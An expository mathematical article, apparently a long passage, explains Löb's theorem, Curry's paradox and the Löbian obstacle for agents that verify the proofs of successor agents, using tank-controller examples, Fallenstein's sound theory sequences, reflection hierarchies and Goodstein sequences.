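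A1 succeeds here because it gives A0 a weaker theory than its own. As a result, A0 cannot take an action that ZF proves to be good unless PA also proves it. If A0 reasoned in ZF, it would not have this restriction, but line 2 would then require ZF to prove its own soundness schema, which Löb's theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

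## Why Löb's theorem stops the argument when the theories are the same

Suppose A1 and A0 both reason in the same theory T. A1's argument for building A0 needs the claim that whenever T proves that one of A0's actions leads to ∅ or G, the action does lead to ∅ or G. ZF can prove this kind of claim about PA, but by Löb's theorem, T can prove it about itself only if T already proves, for each of A0's possible actions, that the action leads to ∅ or G.

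### The three rules

From here on, □φ means that φ is provable in T. The proof uses the three derivability conditions:

- Rule 1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Rule 2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Rule 3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

Rule 2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then ψ as a last line, is a proof of ψ, and this procedure can be described in T for all proofs at once.

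Rule 3 is less obvious, because T has to prove it for every φ, including sentences that have no proof. For instance, T proves that if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then it is provable that 2 + 2 = 5 is provable. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) takes four conditions on provability from a textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and adds this one. It derives the rule from the form of □φ, which amounts to "there is a number for which a certain calculation gives 0", where the calculation checks whether the number encodes a proof of φ. T can prove that whenever such a calculation gives 0, it is provable that it does. T therefore proves that if some number encodes a proof of φ, it is provable that some number does, which is rule 3.

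### A sentence about its own provability

The proof also needs a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ". L cannot contain itself, since it would then have to be longer than it is. It can, however, contain a description of a number that turns out to be its own code. Löb's construction works like this:

1. Let s(k, m) be the code of the formula you get by taking the formula with code k and putting the number m in place of the variable a. A program can calculate s, so T can reason about it.
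2. Take the formula "if the formula with code s(a, a) is provable, then φ". Suppose its code is 52. (A real code would be enormously larger.)
3. Put 52 in place of a. This gives "if the formula with code s(52, 52) is provable, then φ". Call this sentence L.
4. L came from the formula with code 52 by putting 52 in place of a. By the definition of s, the code of L is therefore s(52, 52).

So the formula that L mentions is L itself. T can prove this by calculation, and therefore proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ.

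### The proof

Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of the following:

1. L → (□L → φ). (This is one half of the equivalence.)
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). (Apply rule 1 to line 1.)
3. □L → □(□L → φ). (Apply rule 2 to line 2.)
4. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ). (This is rule 2 again.)
5. □L → (□□L → □φ). (Combine lines 3 and 4.)
6. □L → □□L. (This is rule 3.)
7. □L → □φ. (Combine lines 5 and 6.)
8. □φ → φ. (This is the assumption.)
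9. □L → φ. (Combine lines 7 and 8.)
10. L. (Line 9 is equivalent to L.)
11. □L. (Apply rule 1 to line 10.)
12. φ. (Combine lines 9 and 11.)

The first seven lines show that if L is provable, then φ is provable too. They don't use the assumption, and they hold for every φ, even a false one. Löb first makes the same argument from outside T. Given a proof of L, rule 1 gives a proof of □L, and the two together give φ. He then formalizes this argument in T, which gives line 7.

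The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. T has then proved that φ holds if L is provable. This is what L means, so T has proved L, and φ follows.

Every step is mechanical, so a program could turn any proof of □φ → φ into a proof of φ. Mathematicians can use the theorem to prove φ in T by deriving φ from the assumption that φ is provable.

### Checking the theorem by machine

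The dozen lines are easy to check by hand. Proving that a particular theory obeys the three rules takes much more work, because it requires defining a proof in the language of arithmetic. In 2015 the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson published a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem that he had checked in Isabelle, a program that verifies formal proofs.

*Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, TYPES 2025) extended Paulson's work to Löb's theorem. The extension needed only about 100 more lines of code, 60 of them for the theorem itself, and no additional axioms.

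They also verified the theorem in Rocq, another proof checker, but assumed the three rules and an axiom about computable functions. For a version of PA with built-in lists, they defined a candidate for □ and proved that it obeys rules 1 and 2. They left rule 3 for later. Their axiom is too weak to yield rule 3, which requires a general statement about all proofs. The axiom guarantees only that PA can prove the right value of a function for each particular number. For example, it would let PA prove that the successor of 0 is 1, that the successor of 1 is 2, and so on, but would not provide a proof of the general statement about all numbers.

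### The Santa Claus paradox

The sentence L resembles the sentence C, "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Sentences of this form seem to prove anything.

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then things are as C claims: if C is true, then Santa Claus exists.
3. We supposed that C is true, so Santa Claus exists.
4. We have now shown, without supposing anything, that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists.
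5. This is what C claims, so C is true.
6. Therefore Santa Claus exists.

Logicians call this Curry's paradox, after Haskell Curry, who published it in 1942. Löb included a version at the end of his paper and remarked that it does not use the word "not". One can therefore use it to look for inconsistencies even in a formal system without a symbol for negation.

The philosopher Graham Priest (Inference, 2021) finds the same structure in the paradox and Löb's proof, even though Löb's result is a theorem and the paradox cannot be right. The paradox relies on the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as the sentence describes them. It uses this principle to go from truth to fact at step 2 and from fact to truth at step 5.

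If we replace "true" with "provable", step 5 still works, because once T has proved L, rule 1 gives a proof that L is provable. But step 2 becomes "if L is provable, then L", an instance of the soundness schema, which we cannot simply assume that T proves. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* states the paradox in terms of provability and derives "I am Santa Claus" only by assuming that any sentence with a proof is true.

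Without that supposition, T can prove only that if L is provable, then "Santa Claus exists" is provable. To prove that Santa Claus exists, T would also have to prove that if his existence is provable, then he exists. Löb's theorem assumes that T can prove this. Under that assumption, the reasoning that produced the paradox shows that T can also prove that Santa Claus exists.

On the usual view, Curry's paradox shows that the principle about truth fails for C and some other sentences. Priest objects that the comparison with provability is inexact, because every instance of the soundness schema for arithmetic is true, though most are unprovable. He would like a theory of arithmetic that proves them all, but such a theory would need a logic in which Löb's proof fails.

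### Putting the successor's actions into the theorem

For the two registers, let b be the action of writing 3 and 5. The line that A1 needs for this action is:

□(b → (∅ ∨ G)) → (b → (∅ ∨ G)).

If T proves this line, then by Löb's theorem, with b → (∅ ∨ G) as φ, T also proves b → (∅ ∨ G). In other words, T proves that if A0 writes 3 and 5, the registers either stay at 0 or end up with a sum of 8 and a product of 12. The line looks safe to prove because writing 3 and 5 gives a product of 15, so there should be no proof that it leads to ∅ or G, and the "if" part of the line should be false.

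The same holds for every other pair. If each register holds a number from 0 to 99, only three of the 10,000 possible writes are acceptable: 2 and 6 in either order, and 0 and 0, which changes nothing. If T proved the line for every write, it would prove that all 10,000 lead to ∅ or G. A0's proof checker lets an action through whenever A0 supplies a valid proof of this kind, so the checker could no longer stop any write.

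In one case, T can harmlessly prove for every write that if A0 makes it, the outcome is ∅ or G. Suppose A1 has simulated A0 and seen that it writes 2 and 6 and then stops. T then proves that A0 never writes 3 and 5, and "if A0 writes 3 and 5, the outcome is ∅ or G" follows trivially. But A1 already knows that A0 is safe, so it does not need to trust A0's proofs.

The line is therefore of no use to A1. A1 was supposed to combine it with a fact learned from A0's program, that A0 acts only on valid proofs. If T can prove the line for every write, then by Löb's theorem T can prove that every write leads to ∅ or G without using any information about the proof checker.

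Fallenstein and Soares give the corresponding result for expected utility. If T proved the missing step for itself, it would prove that every action the successor could take, whatever it had observed, is at least as good as its fallback action. The fallback would then be the worst possible policy. In the register example, where the fallback is to leave both registers alone, T would prove that losing $1000 is at least as good as losing nothing. T can also prove that losing $1000 is worse, so it would be inconsistent.

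### The version with a variable

If the registers have no upper limit, A1 needs one statement that covers infinitely many actions. Suppose that T proves "for every n, □φ(n) → φ(n)". Löb's theorem is about single sentences, but we can apply it to the sentence "for every n, φ(n)". This takes one more fact, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for PA: if a general statement is provable, then so is each of its instances. A proof of "for every n, φ(n)" becomes a proof of φ(7), for example, when one adds φ(7) as a last line. T can then prove the following:

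1. If "for every n, φ(n)" is provable, then for every n, φ(n) is provable. (This is the fact just mentioned.)
2. For every n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n). (This is the assumption.)
3. If "for every n, φ(n)" is provable, then for every n, φ(n). (Combine lines 1 and 2.)
4. For every n, φ(n). (Apply Löb's theorem to line 3.)

Let φ(n) be "if A0 takes action number n, the outcome is ∅ or G". If T proves the general statement that A1 needs, T also proves the single sentence ∀n φ(n), which means that every action A0 could take is acceptable.

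### Adding the missing line as an axiom

An engineer who is convinced that T is sound might add the soundness schema for T to T's axioms. A parent that uses the resulting stronger theory can license a successor that uses T. But to license a successor that also uses the stronger theory, the parent needs that theory's own soundness schema, which the new axioms do not supply.

The engineer could instead write a theory whose axioms include the soundness schema for the theory itself. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-referential construction like the one that produced L makes this possible. They also show that the schema includes the theory's own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem the theory is inconsistent and proves everything.

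An agent with such a theory could not tell good actions from bad ones. For example, suppose a machine M has no proof checker and writes 3 and 5 as soon as someone switches it on. Let φ be "if A1 builds M, the outcome is ∅ or G". The new axioms include □φ → φ, from which the twelve steps of Löb's proof derive φ. A1's criterion for action requires only a proof of φ, so A1 may build M, which costs $1000. A1 can also prove that building M does not lead to ∅ or G, but its criterion does not require it to look for proofs against an action.

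If the engineer leaves the schema out and T is an ordinary theory such as ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, the proof checker remains useful, but A1 cannot complete its argument for building A0. This is the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares stress that it affects even obviously safe changes.

A1 can still prove the weaker statement that if T's theorems about A0's actions are true, then building A0 leads to ∅ or G. The engineer, who believes that T is sound, can conclude from this that A1 should build A0, but A1 cannot, because its criterion requires a proof that building A0 leads to ∅ or G without that condition.

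The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Löb also proved a version of his theorem inside arithmetic, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. An agent such as A1 that reasons in T can therefore prove that it can establish the reliability of T's proofs of φ only if φ is already provable. Arbital notes that the theorem holds for every predicate that obeys the three rules, so replacing □ with another such predicate would not help.

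### Proofs that the agent can check

Löb's theorem does not prevent A1 from accepting proofs. Suppose A0 already exists and sends A1 a proof that writing 2 and 6 leads to ∅ or G. A1 can check the proof line by line. If it is valid, A1 has the proof in T that its criterion requires and may act on it, no matter who found it or how.

T can even prove that each particular proof is reliable. Take any number p and consider the statement "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". As Priest explains in Inference, T can settle for any given number whether it codes a proof of φ. There are two possibilities:

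- If p does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the statement follows.
- If p does not code a proof of φ, then T proves that it does not, and the statement follows because its first part is false.

So T proves the statement for p = 0, p = 1, p = 2 and every other particular number. But the single sentence "for every p, if p codes a proof of φ, then φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem T can prove it only if T proves φ.

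A theory can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Assume that PA is consistent. Then for each number, PA can prove by calculation that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. But PA cannot prove that no number codes such a proof, because that statement is Con(PA). Each calculation deals with one number, and no finite collection of them covers all numbers.

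In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each modification a program makes to itself should carry a proof, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. Löb's theorem does not prevent the program from checking each proof as it arrives. It becomes an obstacle if the program must prove, in the same theory it uses for checking, that every modification it will ever accept is good.

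A1 may learn that a proof exists without having seen it. Suppose that T proves □φ, perhaps because A1 has proved that A0's search will succeed. If T is sound, a proof of φ exists, and A1 can find it by searching long enough or ask A0 for a copy. But A1 cannot infer φ directly from □φ, because that inference fails in some theories. For example, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, but if PA is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1.

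A1 usually has to decide whether to build A0 before A0's proofs exist, so it cannot check them. It knows only that if A0 acts, there will be some valid proof supporting the action.

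## Trusting that a successor is consistent and trusting that it is right

To approve A0, A1 needs to know that A0's theory is right about A0's actions. If the goal is simple enough, A1 can establish this with much less than the soundness schema. For a goal such as "the tank never overflows", A1 only needs to prove that A0's theory is consistent.

### Claims about every number

A Π1 statement has the form "every natural number passes this mechanical check." "The tank never overflows" has this form if the tank's world is a computation. The check for n runs the computation up to moment n and passes if the water is still below the rim. Con(S) also has this form, since it is the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S.

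Let S be a theory that contains basic arithmetic. If S is consistent, every Π1 statement it proves is true, for the following reason:

1. Suppose S proves "every number passes the check", but some number fails, say 1,000.
2. Running the check on 1,000 is a finite calculation. S can reproduce it, so S proves that 1,000 fails.
3. S also proves that 1,000 passes, because this follows from the general statement.
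4. So S proves a sentence and its negation, and is inconsistent.

Logicians call a theory Π1-sound if all the Π1 statements it proves are true. The argument shows that consistent theories are Π1-sound. The converse also holds, because 0 = 1 counts as a false Π1 statement, with a check that every number fails, so a Π1-sound theory does not prove it and is consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, note that even elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, proves the two properties equivalent. Once A1 has proved Con(S), it can therefore also prove that all the Π1 statements S proves are true.

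Step 2 requires that S can reproduce the check. The theory with the mistaken axiom about the first register may be unable to do this. If that axiom is the theory's only information about what the register stores, no calculation in the theory exposes the mistake. Consistency protects against such errors only if S expresses claims about the world as claims about the program that the world runs, and describes that program correctly.

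### A successor that waits for a search to end

Consistency is not enough for goals of the form "some day Y happens". Let W be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". ZF can prove that W is consistent, but W proves that a search through all PA proofs for a contradiction will end some day.

Suppose the tank supplies a village and its outlet valve needs cleaning. The goal is for the valve to be clean and open some day, and by default it stays open and dirty. A successor that reasons in W may consider a plan to close the valve, clean it, start a search for a contradiction in PA, and reopen the valve when the search ends. W proves that the search ends, and therefore that the valve reopens and the goal is met. The proof is valid, so the proof checker accepts it. The search then runs forever, so the village never gets its water back.

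Running the search longer does not expose the mistake. After any number of steps, W can prove by calculation that the search has not ended yet, but this does not contradict the claim that it will end later.

A parent that reasons in ZF and checks only whether its successor's theory is consistent would approve this successor. A deadline would have prevented the failure. If the valve must be open again within 30 days, the plan works only if the search ends in that time. A finite calculation settles whether it does, and W can reproduce that calculation. Since W is also consistent, it does not prove that the plan meets the deadline.

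### Which goals need which kind of trust

A statement that some number passes a mechanical check is called Σ1, and a theory is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 statement it proves is true. W is consistent but not Σ1-sound. More complicated goals combine "every" and "some":

| Goal | Example | What the parent must prove about S |
|---|---|---|
| Never X | The tank never overflows | S is consistent |
| Y by a deadline | The valve is open again within 30 days | S is consistent |
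| Y some day | The valve is some day clean and open | S is Σ1-sound |
| Y again and again | After every day there is a later day on which the valve is cleaned | S is Σ1-sound |
| From some day on, always Y | The valve some day opens and then stays open forever | S is Σ2-sound |

The fourth goal is a Π2 statement, "for every n there is an m", and the fifth is a Σ2 statement, "there is an m such that for every n". The fourth goal still needs no more trust than the third. Suppose S proves that after every day there is a later cleaning, when the last cleaning is actually on day 100. Then S also proves the false Σ1 statement that there is a cleaning after day 100, which a Σ1-sound theory cannot do.

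More generally, a theory is Σn-sound exactly when it is Πn+1-sound, and exactly when it is consistent with every true Πn statement (Łełyk and Walsh 2025, *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*). W fails the last condition for n = 1, because its axiom contradicts the true Π1 statement "PA is consistent".

The successor has to prove a conditional, b → G, so the form of the action b matters too. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the conditional is Π1 if G is Π1 and a bounded calculation can settle whether the successor takes the action. Such a calculation can settle "it opens the valve at nine o'clock" but not "it never touches the valve again", which would make the conditional mean "either it some day touches the valve, or G". Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world",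 assuming that a calculation can settle whether the world has survived up to any given time.

The default outcome causes no difficulty if it is also Π1. "Every m passes the first check, or every n passes the second" is equivalent to "for every pair m and n, m passes the first check or n passes the second". One number can code the pair, so the combined statement is also Π1.

### Why full soundness needs infinitely many sentences

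A parent can state Π1-soundness in one sentence, Con(S), but by Tarski's theorem it can state full soundness only as a schema. To prove the theorem, suppose a formula True(x) held of exactly the codes of true sentences. The construction that produces the sentence L in Löb's proof would then produce a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". That sentence would be true exactly when it is not true, so no such formula exists.

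However, a formula can define truth for Π1 statements alone. A Π1 statement is true if every number passes the check it describes, and the formula expresses this condition. The argument above does not apply to this formula, because "this Π1 statement is not true" means that some number fails the check. That is a Σ1 statement, which the formula does not cover.

Each of the higher classes also has its own truth formula, so one sentence can express soundness for any one class. But Łełyk and Walsh note that no single sentence covers all the classes at once unless one adds a new symbol for truth to the language. Without that symbol, a parent whose successor may pursue any goal that arithmetic can express needs infinitely many sentences.

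### Why the weaker trust does not remove the obstacle

If A1 and its successor A0 both reason in the theory T and have a Π1 goal, A1 only needs to prove that T is consistent, Con(T), to trust A0's proofs. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T). Restricting the agents to Π1 goals therefore lets A1 approve successors with a wider range of theories, but not a successor that uses T.

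Two theories cannot vouch for each other either. Suppose U proves Con(V) and V proves Con(U). The argument then goes as follows:

1. U can check V's proof of Con(U), so U proves that V proves Con(U).
2. U proves that V is consistent, and therefore that every Π1 statement V proves is true.
3. Con(U) is a Π1 statement, so U proves Con(U).
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent.

The same reasoning rules out longer circles, but not an infinite sequence of distinct theories in which each proves the next one consistent.

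### Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories

Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein worked out such a sequence around a MIRI workshop in December 2013, building on earlier work by Herreshoff, Yudkowsky and others. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Fallenstein's write-up among the reports that came out of it. In this sequence the parent comes first, so an agent that uses T0 builds one that uses T1, and so on. The theories are:

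Tn = PA + "if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tn+1 is consistent".

Each theory mentions the next, but a self-referential construction can define them all with a single formula.

If ZFC is consistent, no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, so for each particular n, PA can verify by calculation that n does not code such a proof. Tn therefore proves the condition in its extra axiom, and hence that Tn+1 is consistent. By the equivalence above, Tn also proves that Tn+1 is Π1-sound.

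The condition is always true, so it may look superfluous. But without it PA could prove, in one general statement, that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, and this would make the theories inconsistent. With the condition in place, Fallenstein can prove that T0 is consistent:

1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Some number is then the smallest that codes a proof of 0 = 1. Say it is 3.
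2. The condition in T3 is false, so its extra axiom adds nothing and T3 proves the same theorems as PA. T2 then amounts to PA + Con(PA), T1 to PA + Con(T2), and T0 to PA + Con(T1).
3. ZFC proves that these theories are consistent, and the same argument works for any number in place of 3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T0 is consistent". Equivalently, it proves "if T0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
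4. Now leave ZFC and suppose that T0 really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the proof of the contradiction, so by step 3 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T0 and the later theories are consistent too. If T1 were inconsistent, for example, T0 would prove that T1 is inconsistent. Since T0 also proves Con(T1), T0 would then be inconsistent.

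Each Tn is also sound. Its only axiom outside PA is a conditional whose conclusion is that Tn+1 is consistent. Since Tn+1 is consistent, this axiom is true. The axioms of PA are true too, so everything Tn proves is true. W, by contrast, is consistent but has a false axiom.

An agent with a Π1 goal can use T0 and build a successor that uses T1, which can build one that uses T2, and so on without end. Each successor uses a slightly weaker theory than its parent, since Tn proves Con(Tn+1) and Tn+1 does not. The loss is limited, because every theory in the sequence contains PA. Fallenstein also considered the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of mathematical strength. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that all of them are at the level of PA, but had not had time to check.

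Such a sequence was already known to exist. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a program could generate one, and Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with showing that it could. But PA cannot prove the general statement that each theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. For Fallenstein's theories, PA can prove this for each particular n, but to prove it for all n at once, it would have to rule out every possible contradiction in ZFC.

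An agent does not need the general statement. The agent that uses T0 has to know that T1's proofs about the goal are right, but not whether its successor will be able to build anything.

### Fitting discounted utility into the required form

Fallenstein and Soares wanted to use the sequence for agents that compare expected utilities. At each time step t, such an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, and a weight γt determines how much the reward counts. The weights have a finite sum, so rewards in the distant future count for little. If EU(a, t) is the expected reward at step t after action a, the agent may take a only if it proves:

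Σ γt · EU(a, t) ≥ Σ γt · EU(fallback, t),

where both sums run over all t from 0 onwards.

This compares two infinite sums, so it is not obvious that a mechanical check on each number can express it. Fallenstein and Soares show that it is equivalent to the following, for all M and N:

Σ(t ≤ M) γt · EU(a, t) + Σ(t > M) γt ≥ Σ(t ≤ N) γt · EU(fallback, t).

The left side counts the action's rewards up to step M and the maximum reward of 1 at every later step, so it is never below the action's true total. The right side counts only the fallback's rewards up to step N, so it is never above the fallback's true total. If the action is at least as good as the fallback, the inequality therefore holds for every M and N. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every M and N, the action is at least as good, because both sides approach the true totals as M and N grow.

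For each M and N, a finite calculation can check the inequality if the expected rewards, the weights and the total weight are computable fractions. The weight remaining after step M is the total weight minus the weights up to M, so calculating it requires the total.

The plan to wait for a contradiction in PA fails this test. Let the weights for days 0, 1, 2 and so on be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. An open, dirty valve earns 0.9 a day, an open, clean one earns 1, and a closed one earns 0. The fallback is to leave the valve alone. Under the plan, the valve is closed on day 0, so for M = 0 the left side is

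1/2 × 0 + 1/2 = 0.5.

For N = 1, the right side is

1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.675.

The inequality fails. W can do this calculation, including checking that the search does not end on day 0. Since W is consistent, it does not prove that the plan is at least as good as leaving the valve alone. Discounting has much the same effect here as a deadline.

The phrase "at least as good" in the criterion matters. If the criterion required the action to be strictly better than the fallback, as Schmidhuber's target theorem does, the agent would have to prove that, for some M and N, a low estimate for the action exceeds a high estimate for the fallback. This is a Σ1 statement, and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 statements.

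Fallenstein and Soares report that the sequence leads to a result analogous to their earlier one for a parent and its successor, but they omit the details for lack of space. Their original agent needed only a definition of expected utility in the language of set theory, even if nobody could calculate its value. An agent in the new version must have a program that calculates the expected reward at each step exactly, and few realistic models of the world would provide one.

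### Endless sequences for harder goals

Agents with goals such as "some day the valve is clean and open" would need an endless sequence in which each theory proves the next Σ1-sound. Pakhomov and Walsh show that a program can generate such a sequence. Their theories are Σ1-sound, and therefore Π2-sound, but not entirely true. Each contains a sentence which implies that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ1 statement, when in fact that fragment proves none. A parent can rely on such a successor for "some day" and "again and again" goals, but not for every goal.

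For Σ2-soundness, which goals such as "from some day on, the valve stays open" require, no program can generate an endless sequence. Pakhomov and Walsh prove this for Π3-soundness, which is equivalent, and *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states it for Σ2-soundness. The proof again uses Gödel's second theorem. Let D be the claim that such a sequence exists and that its first theory is Σ2-sound. Now reason in elementary arithmetic with D as an extra axiom:

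1. Take a sequence of the kind D describes and remove its first theory, U. In the rest of the sequence, each theory still proves the next one Σ2-sound. This fact is a true Π2 statement.
2. U is Σ2-sound, so it is consistent with every true Π2 statement, including this one.
3. U also proves that the first of the remaining theories is Σ2-sound. Together with the statement in step 1, this means that the shortened sequence is also of the kind D describes.
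4. So D is consistent with elementary arithmetic.

Elementary arithmetic plus D now proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, this theory is inconsistent, so D is false. The argument does not work for ordinary consistency, because a consistent theory may still contradict the true Π2 statement in step 1.

Łełyk and Walsh studied whether sequences that no program can generate would do better, and found that the answer depends on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic. A machine that builds successors can make little use of such sequences, because it has to work out which axioms to give each successor.

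## How trust runs down from one successor to the next

A parent can license a successor if its axioms include the soundness schema for the successor's theory. This makes the parent's theory stronger than the successor's, so the theory weakens with each generation.

### A stack of theories

Start with a sound theory T, such as PA, and build upwards:

- T+1 is T with the soundness schema for T as additional axioms.
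- T+2 is T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1.
- T+3 is T+2 with the soundness schema for T+2, and so on.

An agent at level n reasons in T+n, and level 0 is T itself. For example, a tank controller at level 3 can build a successor at level 2 because the controller's axioms include the soundness schema for T+2, which provides the step that was missing from A1's argument.

The successor can license a machine at level 1 in the same way, and that machine can license one at level 0. The level 0 machine can still operate the valve based on its own proofs, but it cannot license another machine that reasons in T, because T does not prove its own soundness schema.

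A parent that uses T+3 can skip levels and license a successor that uses T+1 or T, since T+3 also contains the soundness schemas for those theories. It cannot license a successor that uses T+3 or a higher theory. If T+3 is consistent, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving its own soundness schema. It cannot prove the schema for T+4 either. Every theorem of T+3 is a theorem of T+4, and T+3 can prove this, so a proof that T+4 is sound would also show that T+3 is sound.

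### Seven rewrites over set theory

Fallenstein and Soares use ZFC as level 0 and start their agent at level 7. The agent can rewrite itself to use level 6, then level 5, and so on. After seven rewrites it reasons in ZFC, and the same argument does not justify an eighth rewrite. It could still hand over to an even weaker machine that reasons in PA, because ZFC proves that PA is sound.

Adding axioms to ZFC could in principle produce a contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares rule this out by assuming a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. The argument goes as follows:

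1. Let M be the collection of those sets. Whatever ZFC proves holds in M.
2. M contains the ordinary natural numbers, so it also has the ordinary proofs. The statement "if ZFC proves φ(n), then φ(n)" therefore holds in M, and so do all the axioms of level 1.
3. Whatever level 1 proves then holds in M, so the axioms of level 2 hold in M too, and so on for every finite level.

No contradiction can hold in M, so every level is consistent. Logicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

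If the base theory is consistent but unsound, the next theory up can be inconsistent. Let W again be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". W+1 proves that W is consistent, and therefore that PA is consistent, since W contains PA. This contradicts the false axiom, so W+1 is inconsistent.

### Many successors side by side

An agent's level limits how many generations can descend from it, but not how many successors it can build, because an axiom is still available after the agent has used it. A machine at level 7 can build a thousand machines at level 6, using the same schema each time. If it builds ten instead, and each descendant above level 0 builds ten at the next level down, it ends up with 11,111,110 descendants, all within seven generations.

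Each rewrite of a machine's own software counts as a generation, so a machine that keeps improving itself uses up its levels even if only one machine exists at a time. A designer could have the first machine keep its software and build every successor itself, so that they are all at level 6. But then the first machine never improves, and its successors are of limited use if they are meant to design better machines.

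### Starting at level one million

An engineer can start the first agent at a much higher level, such as T+1,000,000. A short program can recognise that theory's axioms, so the extra levels take up almost no memory. If T is sound, every finite level is also sound, so an engineer who believes T is sound has no reason to stop at seven.

A million generations would be plenty for many projects, since they would last more than 2,700 years at one rewrite a day. If the machine rewrote itself a thousand times a second, it would use them up in less than 17 minutes, but the engineer could add more levels before switching it on.

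Fallenstein and Soares nevertheless wrote that the solution with seven levels "does not seem particularly satisfactory", though it might lead to better ideas. Adding more levels does not change the structure. Two machines could have the same hardware and the same knowledge of the tank, with one at level 1 and the other at level 0. Only the machine at level 1 may hand over to a successor that reasons in T, even though the successor would be equally safe in both cases and the machines differ only in a number that the engineer chose.

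The stack also falls short of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, a tiling agent that can approve successors built and justified the same way it is. Every parent has to give its successor a weaker theory. The engineer accepts T+1,000,000 because adding the soundness schema to a sound theory produces another sound theory. The same reasoning supports T+1,000,001, but a machine at level 1,000,000 cannot use it to approve a successor at its own level.

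### Infinite levels

The stack can also continue past all the finite levels. Ordinals extend counting in this way. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. After all of these comes ω·2, and after ω·2, ω·3, ω·4 and so on comes ω². Every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, so a sequence of ordinals that goes down at every step must end. If it never ended, its members would have no smallest one.

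For any ordinal α, the theory T+α consists of T and the soundness schemas for all the theories T+β with β below α. Pakhomov and Walsh give a definition of this kind and show how to express it in arithmetic with a self-referential construction. This requires a notation that represents ordinals as strings a machine can compare, such as "ω·2+3".

T+ω contains the schemas for all the finite levels. An agent at level ω can license a successor at any finite level, such as 5 or one million, but not at level ω. Since only finite levels lie below ω, the agent's first successor must be at a finite level.

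An agent that uses T+ω must also choose its successor's level when it builds the successor, because T+ω proves the soundness of T+n for each finite n separately but cannot prove it for every n in one general statement. Any proof in T+ω has finitely many lines, so it uses axioms from finitely many levels and is already a proof in some T+n. A proof of the general statement would therefore let T+ω prove its own soundness, which Löb's theorem rules out.

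From level ω+2, a line of descent could run as follows:

1. The agent at level ω+2 uses the schema for T+(ω+1) to build a successor at level ω+1.
2. The agent at level ω+1 builds one at level ω.
3. The agent at level ω has to pick a finite level. It picks 3.
4. The agent at level 3 builds one at level 2, which builds one at level 1, which builds one at level 0.

The line ends after six constructions. If the agent at level ω had picked one million, it would have ended after 1,000,003.

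Infinite levels therefore let the engineer leave the number of generations open. If an agent at level ω learns that the tank will stand for 400 years, with a new controller every year, it can choose a level above 400 for its successor. An agent at level ω·2 can postpone part of the decision. It can build a successor at a level such as ω+50, and only the later agent that reaches level ω has to pick another number. An agent at level ω² also decides, when it chooses its successor's level, how many such choices will follow. But each successor is at a lower ordinal than its parent, so every line of successors ends, however high it starts.

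### Goodstein sequences

Each successor can also prove less than its parent. For example, T+n proves that T+(n−1) is consistent, which T+(n−1) does not prove. The loss can extend beyond statements about consistency, since PA+1 also proves a theorem about ordinary whole numbers that PA does not.

It concerns sequences that the logician Reuben Goodstein described in 1944. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way, so that 4 becomes 2². Replace every 2 by 3, which gives 3³ = 27, and subtract 1. Write the result, 26, in powers of 3, replace every 3 by 4, and subtract 1 again. Continue with 5, 6 and so on, and stop if you reach 0. The sequence from 4 begins like this:

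| Base | Number | Written in this base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, even though, as *On inverse Goodstein sequences* (2023) explains, the growing base makes subtracting 1 look negligible if the starting number is large enough. The sequence that starts at 4 takes so many steps to reach 0 that the number of steps has more than 120 million digits.

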